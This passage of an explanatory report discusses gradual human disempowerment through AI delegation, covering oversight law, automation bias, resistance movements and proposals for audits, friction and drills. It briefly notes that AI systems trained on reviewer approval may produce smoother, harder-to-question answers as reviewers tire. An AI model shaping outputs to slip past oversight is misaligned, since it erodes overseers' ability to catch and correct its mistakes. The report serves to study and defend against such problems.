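Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep their influence by owning the economy, though they accept that people might live well this way. Even if wages fell to nothing, shareholders could collect the profits of AI companies and vote on who ran them. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and then lost power to entrepreneurs.

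Suppose one group owns half of a country's wealth, and its holdings grow by 2% a year while the country's wealth grows by 10%. After 30 years the group is about 80% richer, but its share has fallen from 50% to about 5%. Landowners could have avoided some of this decline by buying shares in railways, and people today can invest in funds that hold shares in thousands of companies. Broad ownership could therefore preserve much more influence than the comparison with landowners suggests, as long as ordinary investors could buy into the fastest-growing firms.

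People can own shares without deciding how those shares are voted, and funds might leave that decision to software. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims, so they cannot rely on ownership to protect them if they lose control of the state.

Many people own few or no shares. If ownership remained narrow, a small group could keep its influence while everyone else lost theirs. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned of a similar outcome in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She said that rising inequality and a declining ability to understand the world could gradually give a small elite practical control over political and economic decisions, and that this might be as dangerous as a military coup.

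### Four obstacles to taking decisions back

Moon and Boudreaux refer to theories in which people pass a threshold and no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take decisions back. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux adds that removing AI systems could be costly and complex once institutions have built them into many decisions. Each obstacle needs a different remedy. For example, a country could train thousands of experts and still have no institution where they could use their skills.

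The time needed to recover lost skills depends on how many experts are left to teach them. Suppose each expert can train two others every three years. A profession with 90 experts can grow to 270 in three years, but one with ten needs nine years to reach that number. If none are left, people have to relearn the work from records, by trial and error, or from the AI system they want to replace.

The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a theoretical model in which people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning, which gradually erodes the general knowledge that everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but the harm from very accurate AI outweighs the benefit. There can also be a tipping point, because general knowledge lasts only if people keep learning. The evidence on endoscopists and pilots is mixed and does not show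 whether real professions have such a tipping point.

Skilled people also need institutions to work in. A retired judge may remember how to decide a welfare appeal, but she cannot hear one if the government has closed the tribunal and abolished the right to appeal. Rebuilding the tribunal would take new legislation, money and staff, and people might not trust it until it had been deciding cases for years. Researchers have little direct evidence about this obstacle because the courts and agencies they have studied mostly kept their human procedures.

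People may have the skills and institutions to take decisions back from AI systems but lack the political standing to make leaders listen. Workers whose strikes no longer stop production have less to bargain with, and companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits opposing them. This obstacle is the most speculative of the four because it depends on the argument about why governments need their citizens.

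Political standing can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that a little over a quarter of the world's people live in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016. Anyone who blamed AI for a further decline would have to separate its effect from that of the existing causes.

Cost can prevent a return to human decision-making even when the other obstacles are absent. The loan officer's bank might be able to rehire nine former colleagues, but it would have to pay their salaries, run the old and new systems together for a while, and offer slower service than its rival. British financial firms' dependence on their cloud providers is some evidence that this obstacle exists today.

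Switching back to human staff is also harder if many institutions do it at once. Suppose that 20 banks each plan to hire nine retired loan officers if their lending software fails, and that 60 retired officers are willing to return. Any six of the banks could carry out their plans at the same time. But if all 20 use the same supplier and its software fails, they will need 180 officers, and two-thirds of the jobs will stay empty. Each bank could have truthfully told its regulator that it had found enough people to replace the software.

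## What slows or reverses the process: resistance, law and deliberate practice

People may resist AI well before they lose the skills, institutions and political standing they need to take back control of decisions. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out most of this resistance. Other researchers expect organisations to adopt AI slowly even if no one resists.

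### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, a bank that delegates lending dismisses its loan officers, and then has to delegate more because it has too few left. Feedback can also reduce delegation, for instance if the dismissed officers organise, win public support and force the bank to hire them back. Jedlička argues that a theory that omits such conflict treats people as onlookers.

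People have often resisted new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. But the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also imagines their opponents forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, whose livelihoods depend on the spread of AI.

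People also act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Workers who wrongly blame AI for layoffs, for example, may still campaign against it.

Jedlička expects countries to follow different paths. He thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses with less conflict, while China's Communist Party can tightly control both AI and public discussion of it. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, warn that humans' loss of influence could be global and permanent.

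Jedlička overstates what the theory omits. Kulveit and colleagues do count voting, strikes and boycotts among the ways people keep institutions aligned, but they argue that AI weakens all of these. The disagreement is about whether people will resist strongly enough while they still have the means. Jedlička does not claim to predict this. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

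### What resistance has to overcome

Protest does not remove the incentives to delegate. Kulveit told CBS News that people will probably lose if all they do is compete with machines. In the game between the two banks, a boycott would work like the liability charge. If it cost the banks too little, they would lose some money but both would go on delegating their lending decisions. Where delegation is very profitable, the boycott would have to cost them even more to make them stop once both had delegated.

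Resistance also becomes harder as delegation spreads, so people have the most power to resist early on, when they have lost little and have the least reason to. If a bank's ten loan officers strike before it buys software, they can stop its lending. Once the bank has bought the software and kept only one officer, she can delay only her 20 flagged files. Sahoo describes the same problem in government, where institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck remove it, which leaves people less able to contest later decisions.

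Jedlička answers that people also react to losses they expect. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development or use. If that happened early, people would still have jobs to strike from and governments that needed their taxes. But he concedes that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading.

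Differences between countries help most where a national law can cover every competitor. If a government requires all banks that lend to its residents to review their decisions, no bank loses customers to a rival that skips the review, but it can't require a foreign army to review its strikes. Countries that keep human procedures could also later supply teachers and working examples to countries that have abandoned them.

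### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another reason to doubt a smooth loss of control. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that AI's main economic and social effects will take decades. It argues that better AI models have little effect until companies build useful products from them and other organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

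Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, including criminal risk scores and child-protection scores. Most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already recognised the condition.

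In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI causes harm when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. Governments, employers and users therefore have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also want many limits on AI to sit outside the system itself, so that it cannot remove them by improving itself. An automatic block on orders, which Knight Capital lacked, is one such limit.

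Slow adoption gives people time to act, but it does not rule out gradual marginalisation. Electricity also spread slowly, and few factories could now run without it. Adoption is also uneven. Courts still mostly use older statistical methods, while Utah has let software write prescriptions.

The bigger disagreement is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and expect people's work to consist more and more of controlling AI. The loan officer who approves 400 recommendations a day already has such a job, but she controls very little. People could therefore have the jobs Narayanan and Kapoor predict and still lose effective authority. Whether people keep control depends on whether supervisors can find and correct mistakes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds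 "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

### Protests, laws and pauses in 2026

A protest, law or pause reverses gradual marginalisation only if someone regains the practical ability to change decisions. Utah's medical board regained a little of that ability in 2026 when, after its letter of protest, the state let it choose the doctor who will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews. The board succeeded partly because the state still wanted its cooperation.

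Strikes can have a similar effect. Jedlička cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which writers demanded rules on AI. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, so writers still decide whether to use it. But the writers were able to stop production because the studios still needed them.

Other protests aim to stop the development of more advanced AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI systems by feeding them bad training data. Employees of an AI company can also write to its managers asking them to slow down or turn away a customer. If the managers agree, the employees have influenced their company, but loan applicants have not gained any power over the software that assesses them.

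The pauses in training that some AI developers announced in 2026 delay new models, but banks, hospitals and armies keep using the ones they have. A pause returns authority to a developer's staff if they use the time to regain control of systems they no longer understand. It gives other institutions only time, which they could use to train people or to delegate more decisions to AI.

Laws can regulate these institutions directly, but only some laws return decisions to people. Requiring employers to have their hiring software audited for discrimination may make the software treat applicants more fairly, even if no manager can overrule it. A right to have a person reconsider a rejection returns the decision to a human, as long as that person has the time and information to reach a different answer. The EU's AI Act tries to ensure this through rules on human oversight.

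### What the EU requires of human overseers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring workers, scoring borrowers and deciding asylum claims. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

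Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The Act doesn't require anyone to prevent the bias. A provider could warn the loan officer about it in a training course, but she would still have 72 seconds for each file. Training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

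The law also divides responsibility awkwardly. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider. The provider can change what appears on a loan officer's screen, but it does not control how many files the bank gives her or whether her manager complains when she is slow. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law therefore does too little about workplace causes of bias.

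Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator usually has to know what the right decision was. If a loan officer accepts a system's recommendation to refuse a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have a more definite requirement to meet.

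In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The delay gives companies and regulators more time to agree on standards, but it also gives banks more time to delegate decisions to AI before the duties apply, which may make human review harder to bring back.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people are often unable to correct an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule that relies on them to do so can make a flawed system look acceptable. He also argued that such a rule lets an agency blame the person who approved the output instead of the officials who bought the software.

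SCHUFA argued in its defence that its business partners made the lending decisions. The court rejected this argument, but only after an applicant had sued.

Later evidence partly supports Green. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city made outcomes worse when they overrode the software. But the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial, who knew the details of each new allegation, seem to have done better with the risk score than the software would have done alone. Green is right that lawmakers cannot assume oversight works, though it can work in some conditions. There is less evidence on his claim that oversight rules help bad systems gain acceptance, because the trials tested how well people decided, not why institutions had adopted the software.

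Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works. A bank could test its oversight by putting known mistakes into a loan officer's files and counting how many she catches. If she caught few, her sign-off on decisions would be a poor reason to allow the software.

### Deliberate friction

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. They extend Bainbridge's argument to systems that produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. They propose adding friction, meaning deliberate interruptions that make people think, and changing how organisations schedule and reward the work. Mitchell told CBS News that technology companies generally want their products to be frictionless.

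Their proposals would change the loan officer's day in several ways:

- She records her own decision on a file before the software shows its recommendation.
- Before an important approval, the software asks her which assumption it rests on, or what evidence would change her mind.
- The bank limits her hours of review, makes her take breaks and stops rewarding her for the number of files she finishes.
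- She regularly assesses some applications without AI, to keep her skills.
- The bank plants known errors among the recommendations, and gives her a rest or more training if she misses too many.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose new warning signs. One is a reviewer who stops asking for extra information when the stakes rise. Another is an AI system whose answers become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer gets tired. They worry about the second sign because developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may produce smoother answers that are even harder to question.

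Deliberately slowing human reviewers down uses up the time that delegation saved. If the loan officer spent 12 minutes forming her own view of each of the day's 400 files, the work would take 80 hours, a full day for ten officers. Doing this for a random 20 files would take four hours. The bank therefore has to choose which files she reviews this way, and a poor choice would have her spend that time on easy cases.

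Planting errors is a less expensive way for a bank to test whether an employee is checking the AI's decisions. Suppose the bank plants two errors a day and removes them before they affect a customer. After 20 working days she has seen 40, and if she has caught ten, her detection rate is probably between 14% and 40%. This estimate is rough, but the bank couldn't learn from her approval rate whether she was checking.

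This kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse it to judge staff performance. Staff may also learn to game the measure. If the bank rewarded overrides, for example, officers could override harmless recommendations to improve their figures.

### What researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues support their proposals with earlier research but report no trial of all of them together. Researchers have tested some of the proposals, mostly in short experiments. The behavioural nudge improved physicians' diagnoses, although its warnings came from other AI models. In an older study, university students made fewer automation bias errors when researchers held them accountable for accuracy.

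The evidence on recording one's own view first is mixed. Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he consults an AI model because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first did no better in the end than those who saw the AI's analysis first. In Douglas County, caseworkers who had already reached a view nearly always kept it when it conflicted with the risk score. Recording a view first may therefore protect people's effective authority while making them slower to accept good advice. A bank would find this practice most useful where its staff have information the software lacks.

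Nobody has established how much practice without AI is enough to maintain skill. Airline pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely in a simulator, but the researchers did not assign the practice at random. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies conflict on whether using AI causes doctors to lose skill, and neither tested whether regular unaided sessions would prevent the loss. A hospital could test this by assigning some doctors to one AI-free day a week and comparing their unaided detection rates with their colleagues' after a year.

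Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A company that sells such a system could lose customers to a rival whose product is easier to use, so these systems may need the support of employers or the law.

### What RAND's proposals would cost

Moon and Boudreaux recommend four measures that would show whether people are losing influence and help them keep it. Each needs different data:

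| Proposal | Main cost | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test how AI models affect group decisions | Many participants for each kind of decision | What groups choose with and without the AI system |
| Set minimum levels of human participation | Staff time and slower decisions | Who can block a decision, and how long they have to consider it |
| Track who decides over several years | Record-keeping, and some cases decided without AI | Recommendations, overrides, review times and discarded options |
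| Test whether people could take decisions back | Drills, and staff who keep their skills | How much work people complete without AI, and how well |

Developers already test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but not for their effect on human decision-making. Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to fill this gap. An audit might compare committees that see all ten options with committees that see an AI system's shortlist of three. If the shortlist raised the share of committees choosing a certain option from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 committees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five members per committee, that would be nearly 4,000 people. The result would apply to only one kind of decision and would depend on how the institution used the model, so developers could not do all the testing before release.

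It is easy to write a rule requiring a minimum number of people in each decision, but requiring only their presence would achieve little. On the five-seat committee, requiring at least one person in every minimal coalition would allow at most two AI seats, and requiring two people would allow only one AI seat. The loan officer already satisfies this kind of rule, because each of her 400 approvals includes a person. To be useful, the rule would also have to guarantee her time and information. If 100 of the 400 files were refusals and the law required 12 minutes for each, the bank would need 20 hours of review a day, or two and a half officers.

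*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and some time-critical defences would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack that is obviously wrong, but not to check whether the target is the right one.

To track who decides, institutions can start with records that many already keep, such as the software's recommendation, the final decision and the time between them. Those records can't show what people would have decided alone. To test that, a bank with 400 loan applications could withhold the recommendation for a random 5% of them. At 12 minutes each, these 20 applications would take half of an officer's day. If officers refused 25% of them but 35% of the applications that came with a recommendation, the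 bank would know that the software was changing decisions, even if nobody ever overrode it. To track how the software limits the options people consider, institutions would also need it to save the options it discarded, so that someone could check a sample.

Moon and Boudreaux's last proposal is to measure whether an institution could restore human decision-making. The loan officer's bank could test this by switching off its software for a day. Working alone, she would decide about 40 applications, and the other 360 customers would wait until the software returned. A bank could tolerate that delay, and the drill would also give her practice working without AI. A power grid or an airliner in flight would need a simulator instead. A drill also tests only the institution that runs it. If 20 banks were all counting on the same 60 retired loan officers, each could pass its own drill, and a regulator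 would discover the shortage only by comparing the banks' lists of names.
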